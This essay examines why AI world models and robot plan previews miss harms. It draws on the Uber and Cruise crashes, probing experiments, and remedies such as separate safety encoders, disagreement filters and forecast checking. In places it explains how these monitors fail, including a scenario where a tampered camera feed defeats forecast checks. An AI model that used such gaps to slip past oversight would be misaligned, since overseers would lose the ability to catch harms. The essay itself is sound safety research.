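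Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped action suppression. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this result is weak evidence of whether its earlier concern about false alarms was justified at 45 mph.

### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

The main technical record of the Cruise crash is an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, which Cruise (2024) published along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise hired both firms, so their reports need some caution. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel also represents General Motors. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis has large parts blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from the two documents and reached harsher conclusions.

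| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and that of a Nissan in the next lane are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, with the car 21.5 feet short of the point of impact |
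| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to move again |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The software had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute before the Cruise car hit her. Almost two seconds before the Nissan struck her, it was predicting paths for her and the Nissan that could end in a collision. But it compared each path only with the Cruise car's own, so it didn't check whether the other two might collide. The Nissan's collision with her was represented but unreported, and a simple comparison of their predicted paths would have flagged it.

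It is harder to judge how much this mattered, because you can know that a car is about to hit someone without knowing where she will land. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation, in which a brake command as late as 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point. Koopman argues that the car could have stopped in time even if it had reacted only when she entered its lane.

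The car eventually braked because the software detected that the space ahead was occupied, although it had no reliable track of what was there. Koopman credits this detection with prompting the emergency stop, since the software treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible person.

### Why the car moved again

Just before impact, the woman was so close to the car that the lidars could still detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore tracked her as being beside the car when she was in front of it. When the car registered a collision, the software used this track and recorded a side impact.

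A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop in place. The side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software didn't classify the position as a place to stop. After stopping for about a twentieth of a second, the car drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman.

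The left wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

The wheels also provided evidence of the woman under the car. About 3.8 seconds after impact, the traction control came on because her body was resisting the car's motion. Two seconds later, a mismatch between the wheel speeds put the car into a fault state, which made it stop. The software still had no record of a person underneath. Koopman notes that without the fault, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

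### Where the information was lost

Most of the information was lost in perception, the step that corresponds to an encoder. Some was lost at the sensors, because the lidars had largely stopped detecting the woman by the time of impact. But a camera was still recording her legs, so the car had the information, and its software failed to turn it into a tracked object. The planner's input included a side impact but no person under the car, so pulling over was a reasonable plan. The dragging was an unrepresented harm, much like a collision with the maze block that the camera recorded and the encoder discarded.

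The map error was a separate fault that contributed to the car's movement but didn't hide the woman. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was even though the software had misclassified the impact.

Changing classifications contributed heavily to the Tempe crash, but Exponent found that they did not contribute to the dragging in San Francisco. After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything other than a vehicle or a large object as a vulnerable person, so it made no difference whether the software still labeled the woman a pedestrian. It did need her position, which it had wrong. Because passages are redacted, it is unclear why the brief detection of her legs had no further effect.

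The software did have enough information for a cruder inference. It had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away, then lost track of her, then registered a collision of its own. Koopman argues that, given this history, the car should have stayed still until someone at Cruise's remote assistance centre approved a move. Exponent also accepts that an alert human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

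NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes Cruise's recall as addressing how its cars behaved after a collision. The description doesn't mention better detection of a person under the car. The repair could still be sensible, because a car that always stays put after hitting something doesn't need to locate the person exactly. Cruise has since ceased operations, so there will be no further road evidence of how well the change worked.

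### What people could see

While the Uber car was driving, a tablet displayed its route and movement. The operator would not have learned from this display that the software had detected something ahead and kept changing its classification. Showing the changing classifications might have been a useful warning, because the predicted path of an object that alternates between "vehicle" and "other" deserves little trust. But the operator would have had to look at the tablet to notice the changes, and looking at the road was an easier way to find the woman.

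Until autumn 2017, Uber put a second employee in each car to follow the vehicle's path on a laptop and note anything unusual. The company gave both jobs to one person after it installed the tablet. The NTSB concluded that the tablet simplified the work but that losing the second person removed a safeguard.

The Cruise car had no one in it. Within seconds of the impact, it sent a three-second video of the collision to Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona, who also connected to its live video and sound within five seconds. According to interview notes in the report that Cruise published, one operator described a "ped flung onto hood of AV" and said the bumps were audible. Another said the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator to check these accounts.

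If the notes are accurate, the remote staff had more information than the car's software because they were watching camera footage. But the car had started moving 1.83 seconds after impact, without waiting for them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging altogether.

A display can be based on camera footage or on the software's list of tracked objects. A map of tracked objects is easier to read, but in San Francisco it would not have shown the person under the car. Such a map is still useful to someone who can compare it with the real scene. A passenger could look out of the window and notice that a pedestrian was missing from the screen, but a remote worker would need to see the camera footage as well.

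Passengers are not always there to make the comparison. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block near a school in Santa Monica. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty, according to the NTSB, so a screen inside it could not have helped.

Camera footage doesn't guarantee that viewers will notice a harm, either. By the morning after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging. In meetings with regulators and city officials that day, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video with nine camera views, one of which showed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff had decided to rely on the video and did not point out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which later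 suspended Cruise's driverless permit, said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency.

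## How to tell which blind spot a preview has

A learned latent state has no entries with readable names, unlike the object lists in the Uber and Cruise cars. To find out why a preview left out a harm, a developer has to run experiments on the model, and the earlier cases suggest an order for them.

### Four comparisons

The developer first names one harm precisely enough to label it, such as "the pan scorches the tea towel", and then builds minimal pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair have the same kitchen, camera position and planned movement, but the pan is hot in one and cold in the other. The pans, towels and lighting should vary from pair to pair.

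The first check is whether the preview shows the plan the robot will carry out. In their survey, Wang and colleagues recommend action-swap tests, which keep the scene fixed, change the actions and check that the predicted future changes to match. If the video still shows the pan landing beside the towel when the actions put it in the sink, the preview shows a different plan, and the comparisons below won't show why the harm is missing.

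Otherwise the developer tries to tell the hot member of each pair from the cold one, first using the previews, then the predicted latent states, then the present latent states. The last attempt uses the raw sensor readings and a new encoder trained only for this task.

| Previews | Predicted latent states | Present latent states | Raw readings, fresh encoder | Where the loss occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
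| Same | Different | Not needed | Not needed | Display | Wax forecast shown only in colour (hypothetical) |
| Same | Same | Different | Not needed | Predictor | Ball in a closed box, apart from a faint trace |
| Same | Same | Same | Different | Encoder | Block in the maze |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | Sensor, probably | Rice in an opaque bottle |

Only the first row is a represented-but-unreported harm.

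People should judge the preview comparison, watching one video at a time, because a difference of a few pixels doesn't help if nobody notices it. For the other comparisons, unequal numbers aren't enough, since two recordings of the same cold pan also give slightly different latent states. A probe trained on some pairs and tested on others shows whether the difference is consistent.

The number of test scenes matters too. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* uses 60 scenes per measurement, which gives a 95% margin of error of 13 percentage points around a score of 50%. A probe that is right on 60% of those scenes could easily be performing at chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes nearly 400 scenes.

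If viewers can tell the previews apart, a probe should also find a difference in the predicted latent states. If it doesn't, either the probe missed the difference or the preview has another source, such as the original camera frame.

A table of "same" and "different" entries also hides partial losses, such as model C's in the kitchen example, so it is better to record a score at each stage. When the evidence doesn't point to a single stage, Wang and colleagues leave the attribution open or list several candidates.

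Some researchers decode latent states into pictures instead of training a probe. *Mind the Gap* (2026) decoded both the encoded and the predicted future states from a planning model. Both gave recognisable scenes, so the planner's failures were unlikely to come from a complete loss of visual information. However, a decoded picture of a kitchen could be recognisable and still leave out the hob's red lamp.

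The decoder needs testing on real frames first. Bansal and colleagues trained one for each of their simulated worlds. In a simple two-room world, the decoder's typical error was about half a grey level out of 255, so they treated its pictures as evidence about the world model. In a block-pushing world, the decoder could locate the block and the pusher, but they judged it too inaccurate to treat blur in its pictures as evidence about the model.

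### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can fail because the information is missing or because that probe can't extract it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. By the usual measure, the messages hold a lot of information about the sender's plans because unlimited computing power could decode them, but in practice someone without the key learns almost nothing.

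They therefore define information relative to a set 𝒱 of models that the reader is allowed to use:

H_𝒱(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) that any model f in 𝒱 can reach

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

Here f(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the true label, and H_𝒱(Y) is the lowest average when the models do not use X. I_𝒱 is the ordinary mutual information if 𝒱 contains every possible function. The score for the wax estimated I_𝒱 with 𝒱 limited to linear probes, which is the information that a linear probe can use.

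A representation can hold much more information than a linear probe can use. In the earlier example of a ball behind a screen, if all four combinations of before and after are equally common, the two numbers together hold 1 bit of information about whether the event is possible, but a linear probe can use none of it.

Usable information can also increase from one stage to the next, as it did inside the video generators. A weak probe might therefore miss the hot pan in the present latent state but detect it in the predicted one, even though the predictor got the information from the present state.

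A stronger probe can extract more information but needs more examples. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimating usable information. For typical kinds of model, this bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. The bound is larger for more flexible models. A large network with only 20 scorched towels to learn from may memorise them.

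The developer also has to choose what to feed the probe. Joseph and colleagues mostly averaged the latent vectors of all patches, but they also trained probes that kept the patches separate, because averaging can hide where something is. A hob lamp that fills one patch out of 256 contributes only that fraction of the average. For a model that works from a short run of images, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the probe three consecutive latent states, because a single state may not reveal speed. The signal may also be strongest in a middle layer, as it was for V-JEPA 2.

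Concluding that the sensor is at fault requires the most care. If a fresh encoder really can separate the pairs, the sensor must have recorded the difference, by a result that Mootz and colleagues proved. If it can't, the sensor may not have recorded the difference, or the encoder may have had too little training data. In the opaque bottle example, the conclusion doesn't depend on the encoder's failure, because light from the rice never reaches the camera.

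### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself, while relying little on the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the internal states of the language model ELMo. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which tag belongs to each word. They define selectivity as part-of-speech accuracy minus control-task accuracy.

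| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well, but the large network also does well on meaningless tags, so its extra 0.1 points over the linear probe are only very weak evidence about ELMo.

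Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider adapt the idea to world models by comparing each probe's error with that of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. They also split their data by episode, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. Otherwise, nearly identical frames from one episode could end up in both sets, and a probe could pass by memorising episodes.

A probe that relies on a correlated cue is harder to catch, because it also works on new data. Suppose a developer trains a heat probe on ordinary recordings, half made in the evening and half in the daytime. In the evening recordings 80% of the pans are hot, and in the daytime ones 20% are. A probe that detects only the lighting will be right 80% of the time.

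*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps position as informative as before but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

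In the kitchen example, the developer would shuffle the "hot" and "cold" labels within the evening recordings and, separately, within the daytime ones. The lighting probe would still score 80%, so its selectivity would be zero.

Another way to check is to measure conditional usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information a latent state adds once a given cue is known. The lighting alone removes 0.28 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the pans. If a probe given both the lighting and the latent state also gets 0.28 bits, it has found nothing about heat beyond what the lighting provides.

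Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Plausible Prediction* that a good overall score can mislead. They studied language models that predict what an action on a website will do and then decide whether to execute it, ask the user or block it. People judged 86% of 3,000 predictions plausible. In one example, however, the model correctly predicts that a software update will install but doesn't mention that the update's source is unverified.

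The researchers kept the model frozen and refitted only the rule that turns its scores for the three answers into a decision. For a version of Llama, this raised balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the three answers, by 29 percentage points. Much of the information was therefore still in the scores, but the model's original decisions did not reflect it correctly.

A readout that combined the scores of two models was about 96% accurate overall. Its accuracy fell to 36% within one type of risk that included both cases that called for asking and cases that called for blocking. On 30 sets of three closely matched cases, one for each answer, it got all three right only 9% of the time. It had presumably learned which answer usually goes with which type of risk. Minimal pairs, which are closely matched cases with different correct answers, would reveal the same mistake in a kitchen.

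*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, but the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They suspect that a representation can help with random labels too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents selectivity as the standard baseline. It treats a low value as a sign that the probe's success is ambiguous, which seems the right weight to give it.

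### Readable does not mean used

A probe that passes these checks shows that the latent state represents the harm. Someone could use the probe to build a warning, but the planner may still not use this information when it chooses a plan.

Suppose a planner chooses the plan whose predicted latent state is closest to that of a goal image, which shows the pan on the counter beside a clean towel. Scorching the towel moves the latent state 0.1 from the goal, while putting the pan down a centimetre out of place moves it 0.5. The planner therefore chooses a plan that scorches the towel over a harmless one that puts the pan a centimetre off, even though a probe could detect the scorch every time.

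In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind when they compared four versions of one world model on a block-pushing task. The accuracy of linear probes differed by at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

To test the planner's ranking directly, the researchers ran 64 candidate plans from the same starting point in both the world model and the simulator, then compared the two orderings. On a scale where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation, the basic model scored 0.28. Training it to infer actions from latent states raised the score to 0.42 and the success rate to 64%. The best version scored 0.41 but succeeded 93% of the time, so the ordering of random plans explains only part of the difference in success rates.

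This test needs a simulator or a safe place to carry out bad plans. It also shows only whether the planner ranks plans correctly, which it could do without using the fact the probe found. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that probes can decode information a model never uses, and that changing the representation and observing the effect gives stronger evidence.

With a minimal pair, a developer can copy the heat signal from one latent state to the other. Let w be the direction that the probe uses to detect heat, scaled to length 1:

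z′ = z_cold + ⟨w, z_hot − z_cold⟩ w

The edited state z′ matches the cold pan's state except along w, where it matches the hot pan's. The developer then runs the predictor from z′. If the predictor now forecasts a scorched towel, it uses the heat signal. If the planner also changes its choice, the forecast affects the plan. Because any disturbance might alter the plan, the developer also tests an equally large change in a random direction as a control.

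*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that linear probes could detect many relevant facts inside a model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. But erasing the directions the probes used had little effect on the model's answers, or no more effect than erasing random directions.

An edit can also fail because it changes too few dimensions. Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction of motion represented inside V-JEPA 2, which the model spreads over dozens of dimensions. Editing along one probe's direction left the represented motion more than 80 degrees off target, but editing along all the directions they had found brought it within half a degree. They measured the result with a probe, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edit would also change the model's forecasts.

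### Twenty harmful plans in a thousand

Even a sound probe is hard to evaluate when the harm is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans are harmful. A probe that never flags a plan is 98% accurate. Another probe catches 15 of the 20 harmful plans but also flags 49 of the 980 safe ones (5%).

| Probe | Harms caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Alarms that are right | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
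| Never fires | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% | No alarms | None |
| Fires 64 times | 15 of 20 | 49 | 94.6% | 23% | About a third |

The useful probe has the lower accuracy. Only 15 of its 64 alarms are right, but that still means the chance of harm is 23% after an alarm, compared with 2% overall and about 0.5% when there is no alarm. The probe is well worth having if a false alarm only means that someone takes a second look. If each false alarm stops the robot for an hour, people will probably switch the probe off.

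Testing only on minimal pairs would understate the share of alarms that are false in real use, because half of the test scenes are harmful. With the same rates of catches and false alarms, 94% of the alarms in such a test would be correct. The developer has to recalculate that percentage using the rate of harm expected in real use.

Twenty harmful plans are also too few for a precise estimate, since catching 15 of them is compatible with a true catch rate from 51% to 91%. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting raw counts and confidence intervals for rare, severe hazards, along with how much operation the counts cover. Staging more harmful cases in a test kitchen narrows the interval, if the staged fires resemble real ones.

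### Harms that nobody has named

The procedure only works for harms that someone has named and can label. Testing for scorched towels doesn't show a developer whether the latent state represents a child's hand on the counter or a gas tap left open. A model could pass every test and still miss an important harm that nobody tested for.

Looking at the latent state without labels doesn't solve this, because there is no way to search it for "anything harmful". In a simulator, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider could train a probe for every variable of the physical state, which would cover any hazard that depends on those variables. But the list of variables came from whoever wrote the simulator, and there is no such list for a real kitchen.

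Surveys can at least suggest what to probe for. For robots that handle objects, Wang and colleagues propose probing for whether and how things are in contact, what supports what, whether a grasp is secure and whether an object is fragile. For driving, their list includes right of way and other people's intentions. They ask for at least three kinds of evidence that a latent state is adequate for safety: probes, a measure of how many hazards the state retains, and interventions. They regard probes as diagnostic only, because it takes an intervention to show whether the planner can use the information a probe finds.

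They also propose counting an error as decision-critical if it changes a choice that matters for safety, such as which plans are acceptable or which is safest. By that standard, showing a towel in the wrong shade doesn't matter, but leaving out a scorch mark does if it makes the robot choose a different plan.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues find that studies of predictions seldom show which prediction changed a plan, while tests of behaviour record collisions without examining the model's internal state. Most datasets record only the outcome of the action taken, so they can't show whether a rejected plan would have caused harm. None of the evaluations in the survey measures the internal state, the ranking of alternative plans and physical harm together under one definition of a hazard.

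The maze and hidden-ball experiments don't fill the gap either, because neither traced a harm from the sensor to a person deciding whether to approve a plan.

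## Which remedies address which blind spot

Most remedies repair the loss at only one stage. In the table below, each entry refers to the case in its column heading unless the cell names another. "Probably" marks an entry that follows from how the remedy works but that nobody has tested.

| Remedy | Sensor (wax, rice) | Encoder (maze block) | Predictor (hidden ball) | Rendering (wax shown only in colour) | Mismatched preview (robot video) | Reporter (vault) |
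|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensor | Yes | No | No | No | No | Only as a source of labels |
| Extra sensor in training only | Partly: good lifts, badly timed | Partly: object stiffness | Partly: wax | No | No | Only as a source of labels |
| Separate safety encoder | No | Yes | Probably, while the hazard is in view | Probably, as an alarm | Probably | Probably, for labelled harms |
| Retrained predictor | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
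| Sharper decoder | No | No | Hardly | Not for heat; yes for blurred water squares | No | No |
| Warning light from the predicted latent state | No | No | Perhaps, from a faint trace | Probably | No | Probably, with measured labels |
| Preview made from the chosen actions | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Question-answering world model | No | Probably, for harms in its training questions | Probably, for the same harms | Probably, if someone asks | Probably | Probably, with measured labels |
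| Lower alarm threshold | Partly: fewer spills, many refusals | Partly: 15% of block hazards still pass | Probably partly | No | No | No |
| Disagreement among predictors | No | No | Only for unfamiliar plans | No | No | No |
| Checking forecasts against observations | Rice, once it falls; wax, no | Not if it compares latent states | Yes: slippery road | No | Yes, once the robot moves | No |
| Small, reversible trials | Probably for rice; wax needs a thermometer | Probably | Probably | Only with a thermometer | Probably | Only if someone checks the diamond |
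| Incident reports | After a harm | After a harm: Cruise | After a harm: Uber | After a harm: Uber's late alert | After a harm | Only if someone discovers the theft |

Many of the plain "no" entries follow from the data-processing inequality, because a change at one stage can't restore information that an earlier stage lost.

### Alarms that bypass the preview

The separate safety encoder addresses information lost in the planner's encoder, but its row has entries in almost every column. It doesn't use the planner's latent state, predictor or decoder, so information lost there can't affect it. It checks the actions the robot will carry out, so it still works if the video shows a different plan. However, it covers only the harms in its labels, and only hazards that are still in view.

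A lower alarm threshold reduces missed harms without restoring any information, but stricter targets mean refusing many more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the accepted share of hazards in the maze from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions refused rose from 30% to 67% with the planner's latent state and from 16% to 28% with the separate encoder.

Developers can also easily choose the wrong extra sensor. Kim and colleagues measured how much each sensor reveals about whether rice has spilled, on a scale from 0 to 1. The colour camera scored 0.96 and the touch sensor 0.22. A developer who chose by that score would have left out the touch sensor, the one that made spills easier to predict. Sensors should be scored on how much they reveal about the plan's outcome, not about the present state of the table.

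### What a mismatched remedy costs

A remedy for the wrong stage can leave the viewer worse off. In the maze, a decoder trained on squared error would probably draw the missing block as faint smudges, but one trained to make realistic pictures would draw a single solid block. With seven possible cells, it would put the block in the right place about one time in seven. The viewer would know no more about the hazard and would lose the smudges, which were at least a hint that something was missing.

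A viewer's confidence in a preview affects how often they check. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are harmful, and the viewer distrusts blurry previews enough to inspect the kitchen before 40 of the plans. If the previews give no clue about which plans are harmful, the inspections catch 4 harmful plans on average. If the previews are crisp and the viewer trusts them enough to inspect before only 10 plans, the inspections catch 1 on average.

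The opposite mistake is to fit a thermal camera to a robot when the viewer still sees only colour video. Even if the model then separates hot pans from cold ones perfectly, the robot goes from resembling model A in the example of 100 plans to resembling model B, and the viewer still approves the same 10 plans that lead to fires.

Adding a sensor therefore requires two further changes. Training has to make the model keep the sensor's readings, as Tan and colleagues found for touch. The display then has to show the readings or raise an alarm based on them. A viewer who knows the robot has a thermal camera may reasonably assume that a hot pan would show up on the screen.

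### World models that answer questions

*Semantic World Models* (Berg, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a world model that takes a camera image, a proposed sequence of actions and a question about the result, such as whether the red cube will be on top of the blue one. It answers in words instead of generating a picture.

They started from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that answers questions about still images. They added one component, which converts each action into a vector of the kind the model uses for words. For training data, they took recorded simulator runs, picked a moment in each and jumped up to 20 steps ahead. A program then used the simulator's record of where everything was at the later moment to write questions with correct answers. Training minimises

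−log p(answer | image, actions, question)

This design avoids two problems from earlier cases. The answers come from the simulator's true state rather than from a person watching footage, so training doesn't reward the model for copying a viewer's mistakes. The actions are an input, so the answer should concern the plan in question rather than a typical one.

To plan, Berg and colleagues describe a task as a list of questions with desired answers and weights:

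score(actions) = Σ wᵢ · p(desired answer to question i | image, actions)

In the score for pushing one block to another, "yes" to whether the blocks touch has a weight of 0.8, and "yes" to whether they are closer together has a weight of 0.2. An ordinary controller proposes actions, and the planner adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the score. This raised the average success rate from 14.4% to 81.6% on five block-pushing tasks and from 45.3% to 76.0% on three stacking tasks.

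The researchers also tested a model that first generated a video and then answered questions about its last frame. It averaged 45% on pushing and 47% on stacking. The two planners searched for actions differently, so the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of skipping the video.

This approach could let someone viewing a plan preview ask "Will the towel burn?" without depending on a decoder to draw the flames. But Berg and colleagues' training questions come from fixed lists, with ten types for pushing and six for stacking, and cover only where objects are, what touches what and what has moved. Nothing in this training makes the model keep information about heat or breakage. The model did well on new wordings of familiar questions, and its earlier training on images and text might help it answer questions about fire, but nobody has tested it on a new kind of event.

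A harm can also stay unreported because nobody asks about it when the robot is in use. The network processes the image, the actions and the question together, so its internal state depends on the question. If the viewer asks only whether the pan will reach the counter, the network may never compute whether the towel will burn. A probe on that internal state could then find nothing about the towel burning, even though the model would have answered correctly if asked about it.

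Asking about everything isn't practical either. Asking whether each pair of objects touches takes 28 questions for eight blocks, and would take 4,950 for a kitchen with 100 objects. Berg and colleagues' models, trained on a mix of good and poor demonstrations, answered 93% to 97% of questions correctly in familiar scenes. Even at 97%, about 150 of the 4,950 answers would be wrong for every plan, and viewers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

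Developers may also remove questions about side effects on purpose. In *MobileWorldBench*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe how a phone's screen will change after an action. Using it to compare actions raised one agent's success rate on a set of Android tasks from 46.9% to 54.3%. They used a language model to discard questions about details irrelevant to the action, such as the clock or the battery level. Their benchmark also penalises predictions that are true but irrelevant.

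A relevance filter makes sense for completing tasks, but it could easily remove the question that would reveal a side effect, because a side effect is a change the action wasn't meant to produce. Li and colleagues' questions also come from differences between two screenshots, so a tap that charged a credit card without changing the screen would produce no question.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets a user specify a new harm after training by supplying an image of it. The encoder turns the image into a latent state, and a small network maps this state and the robot's current state into a space where similar failures lie close together. If the two states are close enough in that space, the filter treats the robot's state as a failure. For a robot that sweeps objects across a table, the user can forbid one area and later switch to another without retraining.

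Letting the user specify a harm with an image removes the need to list every harm in advance, but the latent state still has to represent the harm. The user's image passes through the same encoder as the robot's camera images, so if an overheated pan looks the same as a cool one, a photo of it doesn't help.

### When every predictor agrees

Uncertainty estimates are appealing for harms that nobody has named, because they don't need labelled examples of those harms. The filter that Seo and colleagues built avoids actions when several networks disagree about the next latent state. The networks start from different weights but learn from the same recordings, so they tend to agree about situations that the recordings cover well and disagree about the rest. The filter measures the disagreement as

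u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H measures how spread out a prediction is.

Avoiding disagreement works quite well for unfamiliar plans. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. It failed in 41% of 1,000 trials with no filter, 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20% with a filter that also avoided disagreement. The filter that avoided disagreement was more cautious, and 8% of its trials ran out of time, compared with 1% for the ordinary filter.

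In another simulation, Seo and colleagues trained only on recordings of a car that never entered the unsafe part of a map. The filter based on disagreement still recognised 95% of the unsafe states, compared with 56% for a filter that checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar. When a plan leads somewhere the training data don't cover, the world model tends to predict a familiar scene. In one forecast, a car drove into an obstacle region and then jumped to a safe part of the map. A clear, ordinary-looking preview is therefore poor evidence that the training data covered the situation.

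The method fails when all the networks lack the same variable. Suppose ten networks learn from recordings of identical-looking opaque bottles, half of them full. All ten learn that tilting a bottle causes a spill half the time. The average prediction and each network's own prediction are all 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference, u, is zero. If five networks had instead been certain of a spill and five certain of no spill, the average would still be 50%, but each network's own entropy would be zero and u would be 1 bit.

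The formula subtracts the uncertainty that all the networks share, so it removes the uncertainty that a hidden variable causes. Seo and colleagues do this on purpose, because a robot that avoided all uncertainty would get little done. In the block task, a version that didn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty had slightly fewer failures (18%), but it ran out of time in 28% of trials. For the bottles, a display could still show the shared 50%, which would be more useful to a cautious viewer than a note that the networks agree.

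In the maze, the networks would all use latent states that omit the block, so its position couldn't make them disagree. Giving each network its own encoder might expose a block that only some encoders kept, but it wouldn't help with the rice. A safety margin sized to the model's prediction error has the same limit, as *Latent Safety Filters* points out.

### Checking a forecast as it unfolds

A robot can also compare its forecast with what its sensors record next. Cao and Bansal do this in latent space. At every step, their filter computes

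e = ‖z − ẑ‖

where ẑ is the latent state that the model predicted and z is the one that the encoder computes from the new image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius q, then scores the next step by the worst case within that radius:

safety score = the lowest V(z) among all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

V, the value function described for the wax, is negative when the model predicts an unavoidable failure. Large errors widen the radius and lower the score, so the filter intervenes earlier. The filter starts with the widest radius because it has no record of errors yet.

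In the slippery-road test, the disagreement measure stayed low across the whole map, even though the predictions were wrong inside the slippery zone. Another filter, which compared the value function with its training target, didn't help much either, because the function and the target both came from the same faulty world model.

Forecast checking can also catch a preview of the wrong plan, once the robot has started to move. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a two-armed robot whose controller generates up to 64 actions at a time, along with a forecast of what the camera will record. During the movement, a small network compares the latest camera image with the forecast, the remaining actions and the instruction, and decides whether the robot should continue or replan. Across six tasks, the robot succeeded in 75.0% of trials with this check, compared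 with 61.7% when it always carried out all 64 actions and 65.8% when it replanned after every 16, which also took twice as long.

Comparing images directly is less useful, because a large difference may be harmless while a small slip of the gripper ruins the plan. In simulation, a check that compared pixels gave a success rate of 86.7% and took 1.16 seconds each time. The trained network gave 88.9% and took 0.015 seconds.

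But the trained network is far from reliable. Wang and colleagues also ran matched simulations in which the robot always carried on without replanning. The robot failed in 78% of the cases where the network would have ordered a new plan, and in 32% of the cases where the network would not have. The network learned from successful and failed attempts at tasks, so it might react to a dropped cup, but nothing in its training concerned a scorched towel.

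A forecast check can only catch errors in what the sensors record and, if it compares latent states, in what the encoder keeps. In the maze, both the predicted and the observed latent states omit the block until the ball hits it. Comparing decoded images with camera images could expose the omission earlier, but it would have the drawbacks of any pixel comparison. In the vault, the thief's screen makes the camera record exactly what the AI predicted, so the check detects no error.

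The check also comes late. With the rice, the first error may appear when the first grains spill, and stopping then still prevents most of the spill. But if a robot is moving a knife near someone's hand, the check may not detect an error until the person has been injured.

### Small trials, reversible actions and incident reports

A small trial reduces the harm done when a problem is discovered late. A robot that can't distinguish full bottles from empty ones could tilt one slightly over a bowl. If a few grains fall, the bottle isn't empty. The robot doesn't need to have represented the contents in advance, because the outcome reveals them.

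This works for the rice, because the camera records a spill as soon as it happens, but not for the wax. A colour camera may show little difference between wax just below the limit and wax just above it, so an overheated trial could pass as a success. Someone has to check the result another way, such as by measuring the wax with a thermometer or inspecting the diamond in the vault directly.

Trials are also weak evidence about rare harms. If n independent trials cause no harm, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of harm is

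1 − 0.05^(1/n)

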